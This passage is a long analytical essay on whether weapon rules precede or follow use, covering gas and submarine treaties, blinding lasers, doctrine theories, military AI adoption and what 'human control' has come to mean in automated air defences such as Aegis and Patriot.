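The main armies in Europe then fought the Second World War almost without battlefield gas, although they had large stocks. (Nazi Germany murdered prisoners with gas on a vast scale in its camps.) Fear of retaliation fits this pattern better than the protocol does. Italy had ratified the protocol and still used gas in Ethiopia in 1935, and Japan used it repeatedly in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. The United States held back from using gas even though it did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

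Fear of retaliation does not fully explain the wartime restraint. Late in the war, American planners considered gassing Japanese island garrisons, but the United States did not do it, even though Japan could do little in return. Watts calls the restraint "still-unexplained", while the political scientist Jeffrey Legro credits the culture of the armed forces.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further than earlier rules by banning production and stockpiling, requiring members to destroy their stocks, and providing for inspections. None of the earlier rules on bullets, bombing, gas or submarines had inspectors, and many weapons treaties still do not. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, reviewed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

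### Submarines

The submarine rules came from an older custom. A warship that met an enemy merchant ship was supposed to stop it, search it and get the people aboard to safety before sinking it. A surface cruiser could do that, but a submarine had no room for another ship's crew, and a single hit from a deck gun could sink it while it waited on the surface.

American and British diplomats nonetheless wrote the custom into a draft treaty in Washington in 1922. The American delegation had received about 400,000 letters and telegrams for restraints on submarines and 4,000 against. Delegates saw at once that the rules were impractical, and the treaty never took effect. In London in 1930, Britain asked for a complete ban on submarines, failed to get it, and settled for the same rules. A 1936 protocol restated them, and more governments joined. It barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship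 before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a safe place, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted.

Germany joined and in September 1939 ordered its U-boats to follow the rules, but it lifted the restrictions in stages over the following months. Although the United States had gone to war in 1917 largely because German submarines were sinking ships without warning, it dropped the restrictions faster than Germany did. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

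Watts reports that no major naval power kept to the 1936 rules. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, the German naval commander, had broken them but did not punish him for it. Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet, had told the tribunal in writing that American submarines broke them too, from the first day the United States was in the war. A norm that came from practice had replaced a rule that governments had negotiated three times.

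The failure of the 1930 and 1936 submarine rules is weaker evidence against early rules than it looks. The rules came before the Second World War, but submarines had already sunk thousands of merchant ships in the First. The case does count against the claim that existing rules already cover new weapons. The old custom applied to submarines on paper, but a captain who followed it was likely to lose the boat.

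### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers during the talks that led to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments also discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Other governments refused. Some doubted that blinding a soldier was worse than killing one, and others feared a ban would threaten the lasers that armies already used to measure distance and mark targets. When Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

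The Red Cross collected medical evidence on blinding lasers, including that doctors cannot repair the damage. In 1994 it published a pamphlet that compared the lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. In early 1995, manufacturers advertised two lasers that could be used against people, which made it harder for officials to call the threat imaginary. Renic argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the best chance to control a weapon comes at this kind of moment, when a battle-ready version seems imminent.

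The United States had long opposed a ban on blinding laser weapons. In 1995, after lobbying by Human Rights Watch and others, the Pentagon reversed its position and cancelled its research programme shortly before the next treaty meeting. On 13 October 1995, governments adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not cover laser rangefinders or target markers. By July 2024 it had 110 member states, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

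No army has openly fielded a laser meant to blind people since. This is also the only one of the cases in which a military changed its plans before fielding, by cancelling a programme. But militaries gave up little under the ban. A laser needs a line of sight to its target, and a soldier who can see an enemy can usually shoot. According to Watts, the American lasers in development were mainly for disabling optical equipment, so the Pentagon may have given up less through the cancellation than it seems.

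### Do failed rules serve as templates?

Percy and Renic argue that early rules exert a "gravitational pull". Once governments have regulated a weapon, they rarely stop, and lawyers who face a new weapon look for an old text to build on. The bullet bans are their best example. When members of the British parliament asked about the Dum Dum bullet in 1898, the government could answer that it did not explode, but had more trouble with the charge that the bullet broke the spirit of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration. At The Hague the next year, the head of the commission pointed out that Britain had already approved similar language in that declaration.

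The treaties support this. All three of the 1899 bans, on balloons, gas and expanding bullets, cite the St Petersburg text in their preambles, as does *Declaration (XIV) Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907). In 1963 a Tokyo court considering the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki treated even the unratified air rules as customary law.

The claim is very hard to prove wrong, because its defenders can credit the earlier failure if a better rule eventually appears and say it is too soon to tell if none does. Percy and Renic say that progress isn't guaranteed, but they set no date by which a failed rule should have led to a better one.

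One can test the claim by checking whether the people who wrote the later rule used the earlier one, and whether weapons without an early rule did worse.

Bullets and gas pass the first test easily, but air bombing passes it less well. The phrase "by whatever means" survived from the 1907 debate, but the 1977 protocol also followed the destruction of dozens of cities and 30 years of work on protecting civilians. Governments might well have written the protocol even if nobody had ever banned dropping bombs from balloons.

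Early rules do badly on the second test, because weapons without them have sometimes ended up more tightly restricted. Landmines had no early ban, and armies laid hundreds of millions of them in the Second World War. Campaigners won a complete ban in 1997, which had 162 member states by 2015. Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, have a similar history and got their own ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both treaties, but for members they are stricter than anything governments have agreed on bombing. Submarines had three sets of rules between the wars and now have almost none specific to them.

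Percy and Renic could answer that the landmine campaign drew on the principle against unnecessary suffering, which also goes back to 1868. But by that reasoning every weapons treaty since 1868 has the same ancestor, so the claim cannot distinguish one case from another. Early rules appear to give later drafters words and arguments, but there is little evidence that they make a later rule more likely. Even for gas, where the template worked, the later rule came 26 years after the first, with the First World War in between. Percy and Renic apply their argument to autonomous weapons. They think the attempt at a pre-emptive ban has failed but may still help later negotiators.

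### Which weapons tolerate rules

Watts puts less weight on timing and more on the weapons themselves. He reviews the history of more than a dozen kinds, from poison and crossbows to nuclear bombs, and picks out six traits to explain whether rules held.

| Trait | What Watts finds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Governments rarely give up a weapon that reaches otherwise safe targets or wins wars | Submarines and nuclear weapons resisted rules; gas did not |
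| Novelty | Mixed: governments accepted some rules on very new weapons and refused others | Gas accepted in 1899; submarines refused |
| Deployment | Weapons that few armies have fielded are easier to ban | Blinding lasers |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons whose wounds doctors cannot treat in the usual way are easier to ban | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect |
| Disruptiveness | Weapons that threaten the leading powers' advantage nearly always reach the battlefield anyway | Crossbows, submarines |
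| Notoriety | Public disgust helps, and campaigners can create it | Landmines |

In this account, a weapon's effectiveness matters most. That fits the cases well, since governments kept the bans on weapons they could do without. But effectiveness is also the trait that hindsight is most likely to distort. Gas looks ineffective partly because armies had masks by 1918 and seldom used gas afterwards, but in 1899 nobody knew how well it would work.

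Watts finds that attempts to ban disruptive weapons have almost always failed. Percy and Renic point out that a country with something to lose may push hard for a rule, as Britain did on aircraft from 1907. Both can be right, because fear of a rival's weapon leads governments to negotiate but gives the rival no reason to comply once a war starts, which was the problem with Britain's submarine rules.

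Watts cautions that politics, religion, timing and even personalities can outweigh the traits. Governments that refuse to ban a weapon may still accept limits on its use. They would not give up incendiary weapons, but in 1980 they agreed to restrict their use near civilians.

Deployment is the trait that bears most directly on whether rules or weapons come first. If fielding a weapon makes it harder to regulate, there is an advantage to writing the rule early. Watts calls the link between deployment and difficulty of regulation tenuous, since governments are unlikely to field a weapon that plainly breaks the law. Armies may also not have fielded a weapon because they never much wanted it, which would make it easy to ban as well. This seems to be true of blinding lasers. The 1899 ban on gas, which lasted 16 years, is a fairer test of timing because governments agreed to it before they knew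 whether they would want gas.

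## What decides whether rules or weapons come first?

Governments have mostly kept bans on weapons they could do without. That does not explain why the British army, which badly wanted the tank, took two years to produce an agreed manual on using it. In research on military innovation, the best-known explanations for slow change are poor procedure, institutional caution, slow promotion, and a habit of overlooking what soldiers work out for themselves.

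### Four explanations for late doctrine

Holley was a sergeant teaching aerial gunnery in early 1943 when operations researchers found that the lessons were wrong. Holley later wrote *Ideas and Weapons* (1953) to argue for a more systematic way of producing doctrine. The book draws on American aviation in the First World War because the records of the Second World War were still secret.

Holley found that armed forces often issue new equipment in quantity and then get far less out of it than it could deliver. He wanted an explanation that somebody could act on, rather than the popular one that generals are rigid. Mahan had noticed that one or two energetic people can improve a weapon, but tactics change only when a whole profession does. Changing a profession takes an organised way of collecting and comparing reports from the field. In 1978 Holley looked at how the US Army wrote doctrine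 and found statements of who was responsible, but very little on how to write it.

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, attributed the delay to caution in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018) outlines his argument. Armed forces try to avoid the uncertainty of a new doctrine, so they keep the old one. When a foreign threat grows, political leaders fear defeat and intervene. They know little about tactics, so they rely on a military "maverick", an officer prepared to break with colleagues. Posen's examples are British air defence and German armoured warfare in the 1930s. In France, politicians left the army alone, and it settled on a defensive doctrine built around the Maginot Line.

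Gallo's research is evidence against much of this. The US Army changed its doctrine five times between 1945 and 2001. Only one of those changes came during a war, and civilians rarely forced them. Gallo finds four major civilian interventions in the American military over a century. Three reorganised it without changing doctrine, and the fourth, President Kennedy's push for counterinsurgency, failed. The 1930s may also be a poor guide to peacetime, since armies spent those years continuing experiments they had begun in the previous war.

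Stephen Rosen, another American political scientist, argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that officers who want a new way of fighting must first persuade their own service that it would win, an argument Rosen calls a new theory of victory. Respected senior officers must then create a promotion path so that juniors who specialise in it can reach high rank. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) concludes that technology may advance very quickly while the institution takes a generation to change.

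Amphibious landings, one of Rosen's cases, are an exception to the usual order, in which weapons come before rules. The US Marine Corps wrote a manual on landing operations in 1934, years before it had suitable landing craft or had to storm a Japanese-held island. It had time to do so, and officers whose careers depended on getting the subject right.

Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017) reports that Adam Grissom's 2006 review of the field found four schools, which stressed relations between civilians and officers, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. All four described change as coming mainly from the top, and Grissom asked for more work on change that begins with units in the field. The German 88 mm gun is an example of such change. Its designers meant it to shoot down aircraft, but German troops used it against tanks in the Spanish Civil War, even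 though a German army review in 1937 still dismissed it as an anti-tank weapon.

Many researchers took up the suggestion during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and some of their findings suggest that practice does not always end up in a manual. Sergio Catignani's work on the British army, cited by Griffin, suggests that headquarters feels less need to learn from units that adapt well on their own. Nina Kollars studied gun trucks, which soldiers improvised by adding armour and weapons to ordinary lorries. The soldiers' informal networks solved the immediate problem without necessarily leaving anything permanent behind.

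| Explanation | Source of the delay | Does written doctrine trail use? |
|---|---|---|
| Holley | Nobody has organised the collection of experience | Yes, unless staffs can learn enough from trials and exercises |
| Posen | Armed forces avoid uncertainty | Usually, unless a threat makes civilians intervene early |
| Rosen | Promotion paths take a generation to change | It trails the technology, but in a long peace it can precede combat |
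| Grissom | Soldiers find new uses before headquarters does | Yes, and some practices never reach paper |

All four are about advice on fighting well, and limits may come at a different time. Gallo cites Michael Meese's argument that civilian leaders are better at stopping a military innovation than at starting one. Posen has more recently added that armed forces shape their doctrine partly by guessing what civilians want, to head off interference. A service that expects a ban may therefore write its own milder rule first. This gives some reason to expect limits before manuals, but only if someone outside the service knows about the weapon and objects to it.

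### Legro's comparison of three limits in one war

Writing a limit early is of little use if forces drop it when fighting starts. In *Which norms matter?*, the American political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1997) asked why governments in the Second World War kept some limits and abandoned others. He compared submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of gas. Governments had condemned all three between the wars, and at the outset the main European powers said they would hold back. The outcomes then differed, so the cases can be used to compare two explanations.

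One explanation is the strength of the norm. Legro judged this by how specific the rule was, how long it had lasted and how well it had withstood violations, and how widely governments accepted it. By these measures, the submarine rules should have been the most effective, since they were precise and Britain, Germany and the United States had all agreed to them. The rules on bombing should have been the least effective, since no government had ratified the detailed ones.

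The other explanation is organisational culture, the way of fighting that a service takes for granted. Legro identified this culture from sources such as internal planning papers, regulations and exercises. Officers prepare for a forbidden method and press to use it if it suits their service's preferred way of fighting. Otherwise they neglect it, even when the enemy gives them an excuse to use it.

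Military culture predicted restraint better than the formal strength of the rules did. The submarine rules were formally the strongest, yet they collapsed, while the gas rule held between the main European armies. The German navy saw the submarine as a way to cut off British trade. The Royal Navy was devoted to the battleship, and it kept restrictions on its own submarines for months after Germany had begun lifting them. Britain's air force had organised itself around bombing the enemy's homeland and pushed to do so. Armies generally saw gas as a hindrance to the kind of battle they preferred.

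Three kinds of warfare in a single war are weak evidence for a general law. The cases also affected one another, because each government watched what its enemies did. Fear of retaliation predicts restraint in using gas about as well as culture does. The American navy also fits the cultural explanation awkwardly, since it had trained its submarines mainly to work with the battle fleet, yet ordered unrestricted attacks within hours of Pearl Harbor. The norm on bombing was hard to rate because many people between the wars argued that threatening cities would deter or shorten wars.

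A deeper difficulty is that a service's culture overlaps with the usefulness of its weapons. A navy plans around the weapon it expects to win with, so Legro, by looking inside the services, may partly have rediscovered that effective weapons are hard to restrict. The British submarines are the best evidence that culture matters separately, because Britain had both a provocation and a possible advantage and still held back.

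Taken together, Legro's finding and Rosen's work suggest that a rule has a better chance if it comes before a service has built its plans and promotions around the weapon. After that, some of the senior officers who would have to obey the rule owe their rank to what it forbids.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The same problem arises with civilian technology. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called it the "dilemma of control". People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they cannot yet tell what its effects will be. By the time they know the effects, change is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front: *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed how cars were designed and used without much trouble,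 but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

American officials relied on the first half of the dilemma in 1948 when they declined to say when the president should use the atomic bomb. A defence ministry faces the second half when it wants to add a second approver to a targeting system already in service.

Some technologies can be controlled, so the dilemma is false if taken literally to mean that none can. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, checks it against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators have done well when a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. For example, a new factory process may give off a pollutant that chemists have understood for decades. Regulators have also done well with some complicated and dangerous systems, such as airliners and nuclear power stations, where a fairly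 small number of competent organisations could build precautions into equipment and training. They have struggled when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a loosely defined capability with many uses.

Unlike Collingridge's version, this separates autonomous weapons from decision-support software. An autonomous munition kills by blast and fragments, which weapons lawyers understand well, but the way it picks targets is new. Much of the harm from decision-support software depends on how officers treat its recommendations after months of relying on them, and the same program may also plan supply routes. Decision support is therefore the kind of problem that regulators have handled badly.

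Collingridge advised making decisions that people can reverse, rather than relying on better forecasting, so that a technology remains controllable after it has spread. Software should make reversal easier, since engineers can alter it without rebuilding the weapon. But a force would also have to change staffing, training and the pace of operations that commanders have come to expect, and these may be harder to change than the code.

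### Does AI skip the wait for doctrine?

Weapons sometimes come into wide use only after doctrine for them is in place. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in *AI on the Frontline* (2025) that this used to be normal. Her examples are early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the US Navy's first attempts to network its ships for battle. Both worked, but long testing, quarrels between services and slow doctrine kept them in trials or minor roles for years. AI, by contrast, has gone from research to combat in months.

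The claim about the past is too broad. American aircraft tried laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968 but didn't use them on a large scale until 1972. Slow doctrine can't fully explain that delay, because for most of that time the United States had largely stopped bombing North Vietnam, where the bridges and power stations best suited to such bombs were. With other technologies, wartime urgency and easy purchase had shortened the delay long before AI did. The British army sent tanks into battle seven months after it had only a single experimental machine, and the atomic bomb was dropped on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. Kreps also mentions that soldiers in the 1990s adopted commercial satellite-navigation receivers before anyone had organised training or maintenance.

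The claim about AI has better support. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by finding objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year. Developers of Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites and sensors, sent out updates within days while units were fighting. But these are prominent successes, and a fair test would also count military AI projects that stalled.

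Most of the evidence in Kreps's article supports the claim that the time between invention and use has shrunk. It gives less support to Kreps's larger claim, that the gap between what technology makes possible and what doctrine has absorbed has shrunk from years to months. India deployed Akashteer, an AI air-defence network, in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures. In a Pacific exercise, an American soldier paired a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone without any directive or training to do so. NATO officials acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules to their AI systems. In each case use came before doctrine, as it did with the tank, and Kreps warns elsewhere in the article that adoption is moving faster than doctrine.

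If laser-guided bombs did wait for doctrine, the slow paperwork happened to give people time to argue about the weapon before it became central to how a force fought. Software that a unit can download, or that a supplier can update during a campaign, leaves much less time for that. So Kreps's argument, with the correction, gives more reason to expect that practice will set the first standard for military AI.

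### Conditions that favour early rules

Judging by the research and the historical cases, five conditions make a government more likely to write a rule early or to keep it. The scores for military AI are judgements, and a total would seem more precise than it is.

| Condition | Why it helps | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low expected military value | A force gives up little | No | No |
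| Visible use | Outsiders can object and check | Partly | No |
| Few producers | Governments have few parties to bind | No | Partly |
| Peacetime | Officials have time, and no battle depends on the weapon | No, for the forces setting the pace | No, for the forces setting the pace |
| An existing analogy | Drafters can borrow wording and arguments | Yes | Weak |

*Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that treats AI as a race. The strategy directs officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and exercises that make too little use of AI could have their funding reviewed. This gives officers a reason to adopt AI before anyone has shown that it works, so even a system that proves less useful than expected may be hard to restrict.

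*Visibility.* A drone leaves wreckage and often video, although neither proves whether a person or the software chose the target. There is no such evidence at the scene of a strike when the software only made a recommendation on a screen. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, adds that secrecy rules keep outsiders from the data they would need to judge these systems. Even the forces often cannot establish afterwards whether a target was what they thought it was.

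*Producers.* Many companies and some armed groups can assemble a simple autonomous drone from commercially available parts. Fewer companies make the most capable AI models. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. But with four suppliers, a military can turn to another if one imposes a limit it dislikes, and units can adapt open-source tools without any contract.

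Most governments are not at war and could take their time writing rules, but their suppliers are learning from a war. Brave1, a government-backed Ukrainian accelerator, invites foreign arms companies to try their products at the front. According to Sullivan, the companies get combat data and quick feedback there without waiting months for test permits. A country that later buys such a product gets a design shaped by another country's war.

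*Analogy.* Like an autonomous weapon, a landmine strikes without a person choosing the victim at that moment, so campaigners against autonomous weapons can point to the existing ban on landmines. Decision-support software most closely resembles a staff officer or an intelligence analyst. That comparison weakens the case for new rules, since armies already have rules for taking advice from staff. An analogy can also mislead the people drafting rules, as the comparison between submarines and surface cruisers did.

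Peace, visibility and a good analogy mainly help people write a rule, while low military value and a small number of producers mainly help the rule survive a war. The interwar submarine rules met the first three conditions but neither of the last two, and they failed in the Second World War. Autonomous weapons are in a similar but weaker position, so an early rule on them is possible but would be fragile. Decision-support systems meet almost none of these conditions, so specific limits on them will probably not appear until forces have used the software for years.

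## How did automated air defences shape the meaning of human control?

If forces use targeting software for years before anyone writes limits for it, their habits may determine what those limits mean. Bode and Huelss (2018) make the fullest case for this in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*. They argue that scholars have looked almost entirely at norms that came out of public debate, such as the nuclear taboo Tannenwald describes, and have neglected those that form through practice during design, training and operation, mostly out of public view.

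Bode and Huelss also distinguish fundamental norms from procedural ones. Fundamental norms are general moral principles, such as respect for human rights, while procedural norms cover what works inside an organisation, such as being efficient, obeying orders and keeping your own side alive. Scholars usually assume that procedures put principles into effect, but Bode and Huelss think procedures can also shape principles. For example, everyone may agree that a person must control the use of force, but if a crew has ten seconds to stop a missile, the drill for those ten seconds determines what "control" means in practice, and whoever wrote it was probably thinking about stopping missiles rather than defining human control.

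They do not say that such habits are law. They accept that the use of armed drones falls well short of the standard for customary international law, which requires widespread practice and a belief among states that the law requires or allows it. They also accept that some procedural norms work against autonomy, because armed forces depend on control. The US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them.

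In August 2020 Ingvild Bode began AutoNorms, a project funded by the European Research Council. *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a summary on the European Commission's CORDIS research site, reports that the project found practice had produced a norm of human control with a "minimum quality", which treats a reduced role for people as normal. Much of the evidence comes from air defence, where forces were using automated weapons long before the current debate.

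### From radar contact to launch

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles. Navies saw the need for one in 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying Soviet missiles, and the US Navy has used Phalanx since 1980. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and its current radar can reportedly track more than a hundred objects at once. The first Aegis cruiser joined the fleet in January 1983. Patriot, a land-based missile battery, followed in the mid-1980s.

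All three go through roughly the same steps, which Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, set out. (Tom Watts is a political scientist, neither the law professor nor the author of the Gulf War study.)

| Step | What the system does | Operator in manual mode | Operator in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar picks up an object and measures its speed and course | Watches the display | Watches the display |
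| Classify | Software compares the track with stored profiles and known flight paths, and sends a friend-or-foe query | Judges whether the object is a threat under the rules of engagement | Can object after spotting an error |
| Rank | Software puts several threats in order | Chooses a target, often from the computer's list | Sees the order the software has chosen |
| Engage | The computer selects a launcher or gun and calculates the interception | Authorises the launch | Can stop the launch if there is time |

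Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer gives more help but operators still make every decision to fire. In automatic mode, the system can fire without further human action once an operator has set it to "ready" in response to a reported threat.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, ranks human control on five levels, from a person who deliberates about every target down to no human involvement. On one of the middle levels, the machine needs a person's approval before it attacks, and on the next it attacks unless a person vetoes it in time. Bode and Watts argue that this difference can disappear at machine speed, because an operator with only a few seconds has no more chance to think before approving an attack than before vetoing one. The two levels still differ if the operator fails to respond, because a system that needs approval will not fire.

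### A catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used. Eleven are close-in weapons such as Phalanx, eleven, such as Patriot, defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. For each system they recorded upgrades, automated functions and, where they could find the figures, its reaction time and how many targets it can handle at once. A catalogue contains little about what operators do, so they also studied five cases where such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

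Several of the close-in weapons can reportedly go from detecting a target to firing in about six seconds. Bode and Watts conclude that decades of upgrades moved operators from controlling the weapon to supervising it. An operator now has little to do until the software makes a mistake, and must then notice the mistake, understand it and step in within seconds. For control to be meaningful, according to Bode and Watts, the operator needs to know how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation well, and be able to question what the machine proposes.

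One exception was the upgrade to the French Crotale system, which added an infrared camera. Its maker says operators can now see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner, Iran Air 655, had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and operators on the *Vincennes* mistook it for an F-14 fighter heading towards them. The airliner did not answer their warnings, probably because its pilots were not listening on those channels. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had about four minutes to decide whether to fire. The operators told him that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing.

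The mistake about altitude may have come from a change of track number. Bode and Watts recount that Aegis first listed the airliner as track 4474, then automatically renumbered it 4131 to match the label on another American ship, the *Sides*. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change, so anyone who looked up 4474 for him would have found the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

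The *Sides*, a frigate without Aegis, received the same radar data over a link. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

The Pentagon's inquiry found that Aegis had "performed as designed". The system could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so people had to do it. The inquiry pointed to combat stress and lack of time. The Navy then spent seven years on research, including research into how crews work with such systems, and changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error.

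This case is a poor example of rubber-stamping. The crew acted on a wrong reading while the right one was on the screen, rather than approving a machine's recommendation, and they had minutes to decide. The looser rules of engagement that followed the attack on the *Stark* also encouraged captains to fire early. The case better shows that a person can have the final say, and correct data within reach, and still not understand what is happening.

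### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot became able to intercept ballistic missiles shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, when the US Army ran it in automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Officials credited it with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put its success rate below 9%. The Army still came to trust automatic mode so much that it reduced the crews' training and experience over the next twelve years.

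In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent a friend-or-foe query, got no reply and fired. They had about a minute to decide, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. Another battery later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at it. On 2 April two Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign destroyed friendly aircraft.

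The British inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado:

- The software's criteria came from anti-radiation missiles found all over the world, not from the ones Iraq was known to have.
- The battery was operating on its own.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment may not have been working.
- The Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

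The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also criticised the reliance on software. It found that a largely automatic routine made sense against a heavy missile attack, but that friendly aircraft filled much of the sky over Iraq. Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment had performed badly in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Under new rules of engagement, Patriot crews needed specific permission from air force controllers before they fired. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for years, thought this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves crews so little time to ask for permission. Training became slightly longer but not very different. The laboratory reviewed Patriot and criticised a "blind faith in technology", but the exercises meant to test better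 training did not go as planned and changed little.

After the losses, the Army demanded more human approval, even though this made the weapon less useful. The new permission rule is evidence that practice does not always erode control. The rule changed who approved a launch, but it did much less to help the crew judge whether the software was right.

### From practice to policy language

Bode and Watts infer an unspoken norm that a system counts as under human control if a person approves its output within seconds, or simply doesn't veto it. No government has announced such a standard, but some official statements make sense only if something like it exists. In November 2014 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told Parliament that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. Yet Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told Parliament that Phalanx, once in automatic mode,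 can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision. Both statements can be true if switching on automatic mode counts as the authorisation.

Bode and Watts also cite a 1987 American law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but they are probably mistaken in applying it to Patriot. Congress wrote the provision for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, and it concerns interception early in a missile's flight. Congress set this rule before anyone had built the shield. Their evidence from Hawley is more useful. In Hawley's experience, the Army could satisfy a demand for human control with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

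Governments now argue over the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced in 2013. They began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva the next year, when Phalanx had already been in service for more than thirty years. Crews had rules of engagement throughout that time, but it was decades before anyone tried to define how much a person must know, and how long they need, for their approval to count.

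*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) argues that policy texts still leave the meaning of human control open. The guiding principles that experts agreed in Geneva in 2019 refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction". The call to action from a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague says there should be human oversight, and an American declaration from the same year says senior officials should oversee military AI "effectively and appropriately". Such phrases are easy to agree to because they do not specify what the person must be able to do. Existing practice then determines that, and a force could probably endorse all three texts without changing how it runs a Patriot battery.

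Bode's first recommendation is that governments state what the human is there for. The person might correct the machine's errors, slow a decision down, act as a fail-safe, protect human dignity or make sure someone is accountable. These jobs need very different amounts of time. A name on a form may be enough to hold someone accountable, but a person correcting errors needs enough time to notice them.

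### Does anyone hold this standard?

People can follow a pattern of behaviour without holding it as a standard. Crews who approve a launch in seconds may see this as poor control that fast missiles force on them. Bode says the norm grew unintentionally out of many separate design choices over decades, which makes it hard to distinguish from a habit. If the only evidence for a norm is how people behave, it is also circular to use the norm to explain that behaviour.

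The AutoNorms team looks at how governments treated existing weapons once the public debate began. According to CORDIS, governments ignored these weapons, set them apart because they had human operators, or praised them as best practice. Ignoring them proves little, but a government that sets them apart or praises them is calling their form of human control acceptable. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy exempts some crew-supervised defences from its senior review.

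Better evidence comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons and so had reason to object to these systems. In 2020 it wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome, an Israeli system that intercepts rockets, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Its reasons were that the systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, that they aim at munitions and not people, and that a human can override them. These reasons set a real standard for human control, but a narrower one than Bode and Watts infer.

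The US Navy's disciplinary decisions also suggest a strong norm in favour of firing early to protect one's own ship. The Navy reprimanded the captain of the *Stark*, who had not fired in time, and disciplined nobody for shooting down the Iranian airliner. These decisions don't show that officers regarded a hurried approval as good control.

Specialists have rejected the supposed norm when researchers have asked them directly. Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, reports on a follow-up project involving 47 people, including current and former military personnel, lawyers and engineers. The first theme to emerge was that AI should not reduce human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". The project picked the participants for their expertise and they spoke only for themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of what armed forces think.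 They do show that informed people do not readily defend the low standard.

The sources are also partial. Bode and Watts relied on manufacturers' brochures, ministries' press releases, think-tank reports and the news. They acknowledge that many capabilities are secret, that makers and governments use the word "autonomous" loosely, and that they could not see the rules of engagement. A system that can fire on its own may rarely have permission to do so. The six-second figures describe what a machine can do, not how long an operator took. People had about four minutes in the *Vincennes* case and about one minute in the Tornado case.

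Bode and Watts chose the five incidents because something went wrong in each, so the sample is also biased. They argue that such failures produce far more public information about operators than ordinary use does. That is a fair reason to study them, but the incidents don't show how well operators did the rest of the time.

Even if the norm exists for missile defence, it may not extend to attacks on people. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against a single rule for every autonomous weapon, because milder human control might be enough for some defensive systems. An article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that keeping a person in the loop sometimes works less well than leaving the person out, as in ship self-defence. An incoming missile may hit the ship before a sailor can decide how to respond.

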